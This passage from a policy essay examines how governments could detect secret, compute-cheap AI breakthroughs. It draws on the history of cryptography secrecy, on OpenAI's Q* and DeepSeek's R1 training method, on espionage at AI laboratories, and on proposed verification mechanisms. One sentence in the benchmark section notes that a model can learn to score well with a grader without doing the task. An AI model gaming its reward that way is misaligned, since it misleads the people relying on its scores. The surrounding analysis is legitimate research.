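The dates for differential cryptanalysis are debatable. Counting den Boer's work would shorten the first interval to about 14 years. The second interval is slightly too long, because Coppersmith had already told Biham and Shamir, as their book *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* mentions. The first three rows come from one line of work at one agency, so the table has two independent cases rather than four.

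Nobody at GCHQ or IBM seems to have leaked the method in either case. The secrets ended because other people had access to the problem and the mathematics needed to solve it. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that by the mid-1970s he could see computers and communications merging, and that this would create a need for cryptography outside government. Physical security and loyal staff don't slow down outsiders working on the same problem, so a secret method has a limited life even if its owner never makes a mistake. A later section models this as a rate.

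GCHQ's secret also lost much of its value before the agency could use it, because computers in 1973 were too slow for Cocks's method, and by the time they were fast enough the method was public. The same could happen to someone who discovers an AI method but lacks the hardware to exploit it. But if the method works on ten chips, its discoverer can benefit from the first day. Even the shortest interval in the table, 2 years and 10 months, is longer than the two years at most that Byrnes allows for the whole progression to superintelligence.

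These intervals may be a poor guide to AI. The sample leaves out secrets that nobody has rediscovered and those whose first discoverers have never disclosed them, so typical intervals may be longer. But rediscovery should be faster in AI because more people are searching. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) counted only a few dozen researchers in open cryptography, while tens of thousands of people work on frontier AI. This effect would be weaker if the method lies in a neglected field, as Byrnes expects.

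### Why rediscovery does not expose the first discoverer

Diffie and Hellman had taken nothing from GCHQ, so their paper contained no trace of its work. Readers learned that public-key cryptography was possible, but could not tell that a government had known this for more than six years. GCHQ had good reason to stay quiet, since claiming to have been first would have shown foreign governments how advanced it was.

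Diffie came to suspect that Ellis had invented public-key cryptography, which the British called non-secret encryption. Bomgardner recounts a meeting in a Cheltenham pub, which Ellis described in a classified memorandum of September 1982. Diffie suddenly asked Ellis how he had come to invent non-secret encryption. Ellis answered, "that is what you did. Who said I did?", and Diffie's suspicion was not confirmed for another fifteen years.

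IBM's secret was easier to detect because IBM had built it into a public product. Once outsiders knew about differential cryptanalysis, they could test DES and see that its S-boxes resisted the attack far better than random tables would. This strongly suggested that the designers had known about the attack, and Coppersmith confirmed that they had within four years. Using a secret method in something that others can examine leaves evidence, but nobody can interpret that evidence without knowing the method.

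The first published paper on an AI method that needs little compute may describe a rediscovery. A government could recognise the breakthrough from that paper and still not know that a company or a rival state had been using the method for three years. The original discoverer may also not know that someone else has found the method. GCHQ learned that others had discovered public-key cryptography only because Diffie and Hellman published. If the second discoverer had been another intelligence agency, each agency might have gone on believing that it alone had the secret.

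### How the United States tried to see and stop such work

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, regarded public-key cryptography as classified and had three main ways to deal with outsiders who worked on it.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium where Hellman's group would speak. Meyer warned that articles on encryption fell under arms export rules and that the authors and the institute might face prosecution. Reporters found that he worked for the NSA. According to the agency's own history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), its staff were already debating the use of export rules against publication when Meyer "took matters into his own hands". A Senate committee also found that he had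 acted on his own.

Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that publication was legal, though the lawyer could not rule out a prosecution. On 10 October Hellman presented his students' papers himself, with the students beside him on stage, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The government took no action. *Science* and the *New York Times* had already covered the letter, and that coverage gave the work more publicity than the symposium alone would have.

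Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can issue a secrecy order forbidding an applicant to disclose an invention if an agency thinks disclosure might harm national security. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order, under which he could be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years if he told anyone but federal agents how the device worked.

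*Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (Bremer, 1978) enclosed the standard text of a secrecy order. The applicant must keep the invention from anyone who did not already know of it and report the names and addresses of any foreigners who did. According to the text, the order does not indicate the invention's value. Bremer, a patent lawyer for a Wisconsin research foundation, explained that applicants usually contest an order by showing that the material is already too widely published to be secret. The university instead used its contacts, and the patent office rescinded the order in June 1978.

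Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had a similar experience. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, they applied in October 1977 for a patent on their voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio, and received a secrecy order in April 1978. A reader's comment under Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal history in which two NSA directorates saw no reason to classify the device. One senior official pointed out that it used well-known techniques. The part of the agency responsible for interception disagreed, and the director, Admiral Bobby Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security". The patent office lifted the order in October 1978.

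After those protests Inman sought a new law, found no support in Congress, and settled for cooperation. A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's lawyer proposed voluntary review, which began in 1981. Researchers would send their papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and a researcher who objected could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or comply. Davida, the study group's only dissenter, feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

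Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with their authors. This was a substantial share of a field that produced fewer than 100 papers a year. NSA officials still worried that a "blockbuster" paper containing a radical breakthrough might slip through, because the journal and the agency received each manuscript at the same time. Inman recalled that the review scheme lasted about a decade and fell apart as uses for cryptography multiplied.

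The NSA also reviewed research proposals sent to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American science, so it had a chance to see work before anyone had made a discovery. According to the agency's history, Rivest's proposal passed because it was worded so generally that the reviewers "did not spot the threat", although GCHQ had known of an equivalent method since 1973. Rivest may not have known what he would find. Hellman had tried to help by asking the NSA which subjects to avoid, but its staff would not tell him, since a list of dangerous topics would have revealed what the agency already knew.

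### An AI discoverer who files, publishes or does neither

An AI team that applied for an American patent would give the government a written description of its method. A secrecy order could then keep the method from spreading, and the list of foreigners who had heard about it would help officials judge who else might have it. But a reviewer would first have to pick the application out from other AI applications and see why a few toy results mattered. NSA officials could not agree on a speech scrambler, even though it was in their own field. Davida and Nicolai each waited about six months for their orders, a quarter of Byrnes's two years. A secrecy order forbids disclosure but not use, so the team could go on training its system.

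If the team instead submitted a paper and agreed to voluntary review, officials might see the work early. Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the scheme, because cryptography had few researchers, few troublesome papers and an expert agency that used the subject every day. AI has far more papers and no agency in quite that position. Many AI researchers also post their work online when they submit it, or earlier, so reviewers would have no chance to read it before the public. Review would still help if it made a competent person read papers that officials would otherwise ignore. A letter like Meyer's would not help officials discover a breakthrough, because its writer has to know about the paper already. It might even lead the next group to keep its results secret.

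All three methods would miss a team that neither applied for a patent nor published. IBM had not published its technique either, but the NSA could discuss it with the company because it was advising IBM on DES and had given one of the lead designers a security clearance. The agency may already have known the technique, but it did not need spies or intercepted messages to learn that IBM had it. A small AI team with no government customer would have no such contact unless its members chose to approach the government, as the people who disclosed encryption weaknesses to the NSA in 2026 did.

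## Reasoning models, 2023 to 2025: OpenAI's leak and DeepSeek's open papers

Between 2023 and 2025, the American company OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained language models to work through hard problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its method secret, although unnamed people told reporters that it had found something. DeepSeek published its method piece by piece. The American government therefore had to learn of much the same advance twice, from a company under its own law and from one in a rival state. OpenAI seems to have voluntarily told the government about its work before the public saw it. DeepSeek's work came as a surprise, although anyone could download the papers.

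### How a language model learns to reason

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It does better on a hard problem if it first writes out the steps. Developers used to encourage this by asking for the steps, or by training the model on solutions that people had written. With reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, so people don't need to write solutions.

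*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its reasoning model R1, explains how this worked. The model wrote sixteen answers to each question. An answer earned a reward for being correct and for keeping to a set format, and nobody graded the reasoning in between. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compared each answer with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

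Here r is the reward for one answer, and A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. If four of the sixteen answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer gets an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The older standard algorithm needs a second network to predict the reward an answer is likely to get. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a good deal of computing.

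DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, using only this method. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average human competitor. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the word "wait" suddenly became common as the model began to recheck its work. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added more training stages to produce R1.

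R1-Zero's added training took little compute. Each step used 512 answers, or about 5.3 million in all. At the maximum length, these would total about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, V3. Each token takes more compute in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate it as well as learn from it, but the added compute was still small.

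The method only works with a good underlying model, and that model was expensive. If a model never solves a problem, all sixteen rewards are the same and training can't improve it. R1-Zero could start learning because V3 already got 15.6% of the competition problems right. The advance is therefore only a partial example of a compute-cheap breakthrough, because it took little compute only for those who already had a strong model. In 2023 that meant a few large companies. DeepSeek later widened the group by publishing V3's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

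### What officials heard from OpenAI

The first public sign came in November 2023, a few days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) described a letter in which several researchers warned the board of a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Some at the company thought the project, called Q*, might be a breakthrough. According to one source, the new model could solve mathematical problems at a grade-school level when it had "vast computing resources".

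The whole account came from two unnamed sources. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do, and the researchers who wrote it did not respond. One source said OpenAI had acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to its staff. A spokesperson said the message only alerted staff to certain media stories and did not comment on their accuracy. Other outlets repeated the report, as Hetzner (2023) did in *Fortune* the next day, so an analyst who counted articles would have counted the same two sources many times.

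Altman had given a public hint the day before the board dismissed him, when he told a summit in San Francisco that within the last couple of weeks he had been in the room as OpenAI pushed "the veil of ignorance back". Chief executives often say such things, and the remark would have meant little to anyone who had not heard of Q*. But after the Reuters story, an American official had the project's name and a rough description of it, and could have telephoned OpenAI to ask for more. It is not publicly known whether any official did.

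By the summer of 2024 the project had a new name, Strawberry. In August The Information, a technology news site, reported that Altman's team had demonstrated it to American national security officials that summer. Its source was one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the meetings. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September.

Better evidence of the contact emerged in June 2025, when Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with the military and intelligence agencies, told a conference that her team had talked with senior officials before the first reasoning model came out. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they included people from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy. OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. Mulligan's job gives her a reason to present the company as forthcoming, but she spoke in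 public about officials who could have contradicted her, and her account fits the earlier report. Officials very probably knew of the advance before September 2024, but the newspaper does not mention a demonstration, so they may not have seen it work.

If Q* was a working demonstration by November 2023 and officials first took it seriously when OpenAI briefed them, their detection lag was roughly seven to nine months. Newspaper reports about Q* were available throughout that period, but officials had no reason to believe two anonymous sources about a system that did primary-school maths.

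A more regular arrangement began at the end of that summer, when the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, announced agreements with OpenAI and its rival Anthropic to test models before release, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI strikes security deal with US government, eyes $100 billion valuation* (2024). Such tests can reveal an unexpected ability in a finished model. But they do not cover companies that have not signed, and a developer could have a new method working for months before it has a model to submit.

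### What DeepSeek published, and when

The Chinese half of the story needs no leaks.

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Chinese press profiles of the new company and its ambitions |
| February 2024 | GRPO, in a paper on a small mathematical model |
| December 2024 | V3's weights, and a report with its design and training cost |
| 20 January 2025 | R1's weights, and a report with its training method |
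| 26 January 2025 | DeepSeek's app becomes the most downloaded in Apple's American store |
| 27 January 2025 | Shares in Nvidia fall sharply |
| 28 January 2025 | The White House says it is looking into DeepSeek |

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a way to train with far fewer resources. The paper's model had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and beat every open model of up to 70 billion parameters on the mathematical tests. GRPO accounted for only part of this result, because the company had also trained the model specially for mathematics.

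The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters. The model uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so it does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that an ordinary model of its size would need. DeepSeek also did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, and arranged the work so that chips could exchange data while they calculated. Two of the model's main design features had already appeared in DeepSeek's earlier model, V2.

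The report puts the cost of training at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and states that this excludes all earlier research and experiments. Only $10,000 of the total is for post-training, the last phase, in which V3 learned to reason partly from the output of a model in the R1 series. The total does not include the cost of making that model. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) mentions expert estimates of nearly half a billion dollars for DeepSeek's true compute costs.

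An official with a calculator could have tested the narrower claim on the day the report came out. A common rule puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours equal about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. To train V3 in that time, each chip would have had to perform about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is an ordinary rate and a third of what an H100 can do. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) does a fuller calculation and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours. It concludes that V3 follows the known relation between compute and model size.

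So V3 took about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, two years later. In testimony to a House committee in April 2025, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training about eight months earlier. He judged the two models roughly equal and put V3's cost at about a tenth of Claude's (Fist 2025). He also said that the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year across the industry. Eight months of that trend would explain a factor of 2.5, which leaves a factor of four for DeepSeek's own ingenuity. The estimate for Claude comes from outsiders, so the true remainder could easily be two or eight.

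Investors reacted a month late. Nvidia's shares fell because DeepSeek's success suggested that developers might need fewer advanced chips, yet the figures behind that idea had been public since December. R1 was new, but the free app probably triggered the reaction, because people with no interest in technical reports could try it. The market seems to have overreacted to a model that matched existing predictions about compute quite well.

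### Warner's criticism and the government's answer

On 28 January, eight days after R1 became available, a reporter asked the White House about DeepSeek. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, replied that the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications and that President Trump saw the matter as a wake-up call for American industry, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025).

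Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still doubtful that week. "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" he asked in Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). Someone had suggested to him that China might be lying. It was fair to doubt the claimed cost of training, but engineers with enough chips to run the model could have found out within days how powerful it was. While Warner was still unsure, Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill to cut off cooperation with China on AI, as the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival* reports.

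By the summer Warner had concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "caught off guard", as he put it in an *Economist* article that Mint reprinted as *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025). A Greek summary of the article in To Vima adds that he thought the agencies were doing a wretched job of following Chinese progress. In December, according to Newsio (2025), a small news site, he said this was because they concentrated on foreign governments and militaries and paid too little attention to commercial technology. He said they had seriously expanded their collection on AI, chips and biotechnology only in the previous two or three years. His example this time was an advanced chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which had also surprised Washington.

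Leavitt's remark is the closest thing to an official reply, and she made it before most of this criticism. The agencies may have known more than they could say. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, concedes that much of the agencies' work is classified. It also cites reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the autumn of 2024. But senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. If an analyst somewhere had understood DeepSeek, the warning either did not reach these officials or did not persuade them. Either way, the government had an indication of the breakthrough but did not recognize it.

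### Why public evidence was not enough

GRPO was hard to assess in February 2024, partly because the evidence was incomplete. It looked like a useful way to save resources when training a small mathematical model. Its importance depended on how well it would work on a much stronger model, and V3 would not exist for another ten months. Readers of the first fission papers had the same problem, because nobody had yet measured how many neutrons each fission released.

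Analysts had other Chinese companies to watch besides DeepSeek. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025), published ten days before R1, described 01.AI, which claimed to have trained a model for $3 million with a couple of thousand chips. The model tied for seventh place in a well-known ranking based on users' votes. Hampton warned that details were scarce and that one ranking can mislead. He thought it possible but unlikely that Chinese researchers would leap ahead through better algorithms, because Western laboratories had made most of the recent breakthroughs. He mentioned DeepSeek only in passing. His reading of the public evidence was sensible, but it gave no particular reason to expect R1.

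People outside government knew more. In a Hoover Institution interview, Amy Zegart's interviewer recalled a meeting where DeepSeek surprised specialists on China but not people from American AI companies, who had tracked it for some time. Mulligan, however, called its success jarring for OpenAI, its competitors and the government. Engineers may well have known that DeepSeek was good without expecting it to be the first to match o1. OpenAI had told officials roughly when someone would catch up, and its forecast was accurate, since R1 came about four months after o1 and, by the newspaper's count, five months after the conversation. But the officials had assumed it would be an American company.

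An engineer at an AI company could have explained DeepSeek's papers to an intelligence analyst in an afternoon, but the analyst would first have needed permission to ask. According to The Cipher Brief, intelligence experts must get through onerous bureaucracy before they contact counterparts in American industry, because the agencies treat such contact as collecting foreign intelligence. The agencies also still devote most of their money and staff to traditional threats.

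Fist blamed a shortage of expertise. He told the committee that DeepSeek's research was public and its use of American chips was known, yet Washington's first reaction relied entirely on the company's own account of its abilities. He wanted a team that could use research, code and indirect signs to judge foreign models, including unreleased ones, before they made headlines. He noted that the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45, while the people building the best models are often in their twenties. Age is a poor measure of skill, and his stronger argument is that the government employed almost nobody who had worked on such models.

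### Reading papers and code for a compute-cheap method

If such a team had existed, it could have used five kinds of public evidence. These appear at different times and can mislead in different ways.

A new algorithm in a paper is usually the earliest sign of a breakthrough. GRPO was published eleven months before R1. If a method needed little compute, the paper might contain everything a government laboratory needed to confirm that it worked. The most promising sign is a small model that beats much larger ones, as the one in *DeepSeekMath* did, but often such a model wins because its makers trained it for the one subject it was tested on. Analysts could also make the opposite error and dismiss a real breakthrough because the result looks trivial. The researchers who worked on Q* were excited that it could solve primary-school sums.

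Code and model weights generally come later, if the developer releases them. They let anyone test what a model can do, which is far better than relying on the developer's claims, but they are weak evidence of what it took to make the model. DeepSeek made several small models that reason well by training them on the output of its large one, a technique called distillation. Someone who found one of these small models without knowing its history might wrongly conclude that a small team had learned to build reasoning models from scratch on cheap hardware. To rule out this mistake, a government would have to obtain the training code and train a model from scratch without using another model's output. This is feasible for a compute-cheap method but prohibitive for most others.

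A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and a score higher than the developer's known hardware would explain may be a sign of a better method. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is a good example, because the underlying model stayed the same and the extra compute was small. Outsiders normally see only the final score and have to guess how it was achieved. The test questions may have been in the training data, or the developer may have reported only the tests that went well. A model can also learn to get high marks from a scoring program without doing the task, and DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to score R1-Zero's reasoning because it feared this. Officials could guard against most of these problems by testing the model on their own unpublished questions. They would still depend on the developer for access to the model, so this evidence rarely comes much before a release.

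Prices come later still, because a company must first have something to sell. A very low price may mean that a model is cheap to run, but it doesn't show how much the model cost to train. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, but DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund and could afford to give it away for a while. Anyone who inferred its training cost from its prices would have been guessing. The small team that Byrnes describes would not need customers and might never set a price.

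Staff lists and careers can point to a capable group before it has produced anything remarkable. Zegart and Johnston studied five DeepSeek papers and found that 31 of their 223 authors had worked on all five. The four named as core contributors to the third paper were also core contributors to R1, so an analyst who had followed them would have been watching the right people. These researchers' citation counts also contradict the popular story that DeepSeek succeeded with untested beginners. The median author had been cited 249 times and the median among the 31 was 501, compared with 338 for the team behind o1.

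Careers were less useful as a warning to anyone in the United States. Of the 201 authors whose affiliations the researchers could trace, 111 had studied and worked only in China. Another 49 had spent time at American institutions, but those 65 institutions were spread across 26 states, and none had employed more than three of the authors. No university could have seen that its former students were gathering in one company. Hiring is also a weak sign in a field where every company is hiring. DeepSeek at least had a large office and published long lists of authors, while a team of four that wasn't hiring would leave no such evidence.

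Hardware shortages may help officials decide whose papers to read first. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Mike Kuiken, who sits on a congressional commission on China, told The Washington Times that engineers who cannot get what their competitors have will look for another way. A strong group with few chips has more reason to look for a method that needs little compute than a company with a hundred thousand chips does, and it will probably test its ideas at the small scale where such a method would be noticeable. This narrows the officials' search a little, though many university groups also fit the description.

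### Scanning the literature by machine

No office can read every AI paper, so governments have tried to get computers to do it. In the 2010s IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) to detect emerging technologies automatically from the text of scientific papers and patents and the links between them. Such a system can pick up that a new term is spreading or that several groups have started to cite the same work. These patterns take time to form, and they reflect what researchers already find interesting. A compute-cheap breakthrough in a neglected field might have no citations during the months when a warning would be most useful.

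The study by Zegart and Johnston shows what a small automated search could do by 2025. They used a public research catalogue and their own scripts to reconstruct the careers of about 200 people, which would once have taken many clerks. But they collected the data in February 2025, when everybody already knew which company to look up. They also took the five papers to be all of DeepSeek's openly available research. The paper that introduced GRPO appears not to be among them, so a search by company name can evidently miss an important paper even in hindsight.

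Fist proposed a more ambitious system, a continuously updated map of the world's AI researchers with software to predict whose work would matter most. Federally funded scientists would add reports on foreign colleagues who stood out. These reports might be the more valuable part, because a specialist can see promise in a paper before it has any citations to count.

A program that scans papers for breakthroughs does not have to be very accurate if testing the papers it flags is cheap. Suppose it reads 100,000 AI papers a year, one of which describes a compute-cheap breakthrough. If it catches a real breakthrough 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the other papers, it would flag about 1,000 papers, nearly all of them false alarms. If a government laboratory tested each method for a week on eight chips, at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, the chips would cost about $2.7 million a year.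 The laboratory would also need people who could rebuild about twenty unfamiliar methods a week, and they would be much harder to find than the chips. This approach is affordable only because the method it looks for is cheap to run. It would have done little to reveal the importance of GRPO, whose full effect appeared only on a model as expensive as V3.

It is an open question whether any program could reach that accuracy, and a fair test is hard to set up. One could give a program the papers that were public at the end of February 2024 and see how high it ranked *DeepSeekMath*. A language model is the obvious choice today because it can read a paper's argument as well as count its citations, but a recent model was trained on thousands of later documents that discuss GRPO and may pick the right paper only because of that training. A fair test would need either a model whose training data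 ended before the paper appeared or a list of predictions about this year's papers, which could only be scored later.

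## Spying on AI laboratories

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in one of the company's executive conference rooms in San Francisco. On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked for OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept spoken conversations, and he has pleaded not guilty.

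Spies can get access to what a laboratory's staff say, write and store, including findings that analysts cannot read in papers because the laboratory has not published them yet or never intends to.

### What outsiders could have learned from the known cases

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the complaint alleges that Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings in that room, where people often discussed proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) adds that an unattended bag in another room held his wallet, identification and a second recorder. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or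 customer data.

Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on his own computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from September. Many of these may contain trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). OpenAI thinks the recorder it found had been in place for only two days, but if the prosecutors are right, he had been recording for weeks before anyone noticed.

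The evidence that he did it for a foreign state is weaker. According to a filing described in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. The filing left open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, further his own business or both. His lawyer denies any special or covert ties to the Saudi government. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The judge who then granted him bail said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." A prosecutor said at the same hearing that his computer held trade-secret material. The trial was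 due to begin on 20 January.

Whoever planted the recorder, a foreign agency that had the recordings could have learned which projects were going well and what the company planned to do with them. Executives rarely explain algorithms to one another, but a remark that a model trained on eight chips had matched a much larger one would be strong evidence of a compute-cheap breakthrough, and the agency would know where to look for the method.

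The press reported in 2024 that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum the year before. Such a forum is probably a better source on methods than board meetings, because the people who post there do the research. They may also mention failed experiments, which papers usually leave out. Knowing about these can save months for someone copying the work. The posts assume a lot of background, though, so an intelligence service would need a specialist to understand them.

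Stolen files can be much less useful for detecting such a breakthrough. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* describes the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer accused of uploading more than 500 confidential files while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups. The files covered the building blocks of the data centres where Google trained its models. They would help someone with thousands of chips, but would reveal little about a method that needs only ten.

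Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets* reports that one of three former Apple employees charged in a trade-secret case over the company's car project got six months in prison and had to pay nearly $150,000. Those secrets concerned a single product, which Apple later cancelled. The US Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced To 42 Months In Federal Prison* gives the clearest proof that a foreign state can get help from inside a Californian technology company. A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo of acting as a foreign agent and passing information on Twitter users to Saudi Arabia. He had access to personal data, not AI methods, but a foreign state could recruit an engineer at an AI company in the same way.

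The American government learned about the OpenAI recorder and Ding's uploads from the companies. Google confronted Ding in December 2023, nineteen months after the first upload Engadget describes and seven months after the last. Investigators who examine stolen files or recordings can also show a government what its country's laboratories were working on, but by then a rival may have had the same material for a year or more.

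### How an agency collects on a laboratory

An intelligence agency starts with requirements, which are lists of what ministers and other officials want to know. It chooses targets that might have the answers and collects information from them. Analysts then combine the information and report to the people who asked.

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) argues that the first step works badly for AI. Mulligan, a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA case officer, wrote the article for the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, but gives his own views rather than the CIA's. Case officers, who recruit and handle foreign sources, all know to report anything about terrorism or the Chinese military. But Mulligan writes that an officer who happens to hear something important about AI without instructions to look for it "will not recognize its intelligence value". He wants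 every officer to have basic training in AI and regularly updated requirements, with headquarters supplying technical expertise when needed.

He lists eleven subjects that should interest officials, including chip supply chains, the performance of leading models, evasion of export controls and new sources of training data, but not new learning algorithms. He offers the list only as a set of examples, but an officer who worked from it could talk to the discoverer of such an algorithm and find nothing to report.

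Human intelligence on a small team requires finding someone who knows the secret and will talk. Case officers traditionally recruit sources by appealing to money, ideology or ego, or by using compromising information against them. Mulligan thinks many AI researchers have mixed feelings about their work, and that some care more about AI safety than about competition with China. He suggests telling them that only the United States can ensure that AI is developed carefully. A team of four gives case officers far fewer people to approach than a company with thousands of employees. The four may also be close friends, and anyone who turns down an offer will probably warn the others.

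Some of the best sources volunteer, often by walking into an embassy. Mulligan says most people who do this are deranged, inventing their story, sent by the other side or otherwise useless, and an officer usually can't tell which. A volunteer who brings code for a method that needs little compute is easier to judge, because a government laboratory can test the code within days.

An agency could obtain the method itself through signals intelligence. A small team is likely to keep its code, messages and experiment logs on commercial services, so one break-in might give the agency everything it needed to confirm the breakthrough. Scher doubts that even AI companies' security would hold against a well-resourced state, and notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which are hard to protect. But an agency would need some reason to think an obscure start-up interesting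 before breaking into its computers.

Financial records can show who is hiring and who is renting chips. Renting eight H100s at $2 an hour each, the price DeepSeek assumed, costs about $11,500 a month, and many ordinary software companies spend that much on computing. An analyst could learn almost nothing from a payment of that size alone. It might mean more if the customer were a learning theorist who had just left a good job, and if someone had written in an intercepted message that the latest result "can't be right". Each of these facts is common on its own, and the analyst would still need an AI specialist to judge whether they are significant together.

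### Known and unknown targets

Scher asks how governments could check that nobody was breaking an international agreement that banned some AI research. No such agreement exists, so his proposals need some adapting before they apply to a lawful start-up.

He separates intelligence gathering on known high-risk targets from the search for unknown ones. The known targets are organisations and people, such as OpenAI, whose legitimate work is close to the forbidden kind or who have the skills and resources to do forbidden work. An agency can intercept their communications, track their chip rentals and hiring, and talk to their researchers and people close to them.

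An agency looking for an unknown target must first work out who might be doing such research. Scher compares this to past searches for secret weapons programmes but expects it to be harder, because AI research leaves little physical trace. He names three kinds of likely violators: a secret state project, an established company, and academics or other researchers with few resources. He thinks the third group would progress slowly, if at all, unless it found a new paradigm. A compute-cheap breakthrough would be such an exception, and it would probably come from this third group, which an agency has the least reason to watch.

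The catalogue contains 28 mechanisms in four groups. The last column of the table shows how they apply to a case his paper doesn't cover, a small team doing lawful research with no ban in force.

| Group | Number | Examples | Use against a small lawful team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Interviews if the team agrees; warrants and stings need a suspected crime |
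| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, tests for unexplained gains in ability | Only by consent or under a reporting law |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods, limits on which models may run | Very little, since the team's few chips would probably be undeclared |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Keeping algorithms, data and research-capable AI from spreading | None for detection, though it may slow a thief |

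Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. Both are well established and could begin without new technology, whereas most ways of checking what chips are doing need more research. Scher's conclusion is an informal judgement rather than a test result. It is plausible for a secret state programme, which employs many people who know they are breaking an agreement, but the staff of a four-person start-up that is breaking no rule would have no wrongdoing to report.

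Under a review of training runs, inspectors at large data centres would examine the code of each run for algorithms they had not seen before. A group that had found a method on hidden chips would be caught when it rented a big cluster to scale the method up. This could work for a compute-dependent method like the Transformer, but a discoverer who needed only ten chips would never have to submit a run.

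Inspectors can test a model for unexplained gains only if they can get access to it. Scher says that even then, the result could only justify further investigation, because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model should be from what went into making it.

### A hundred false alarms

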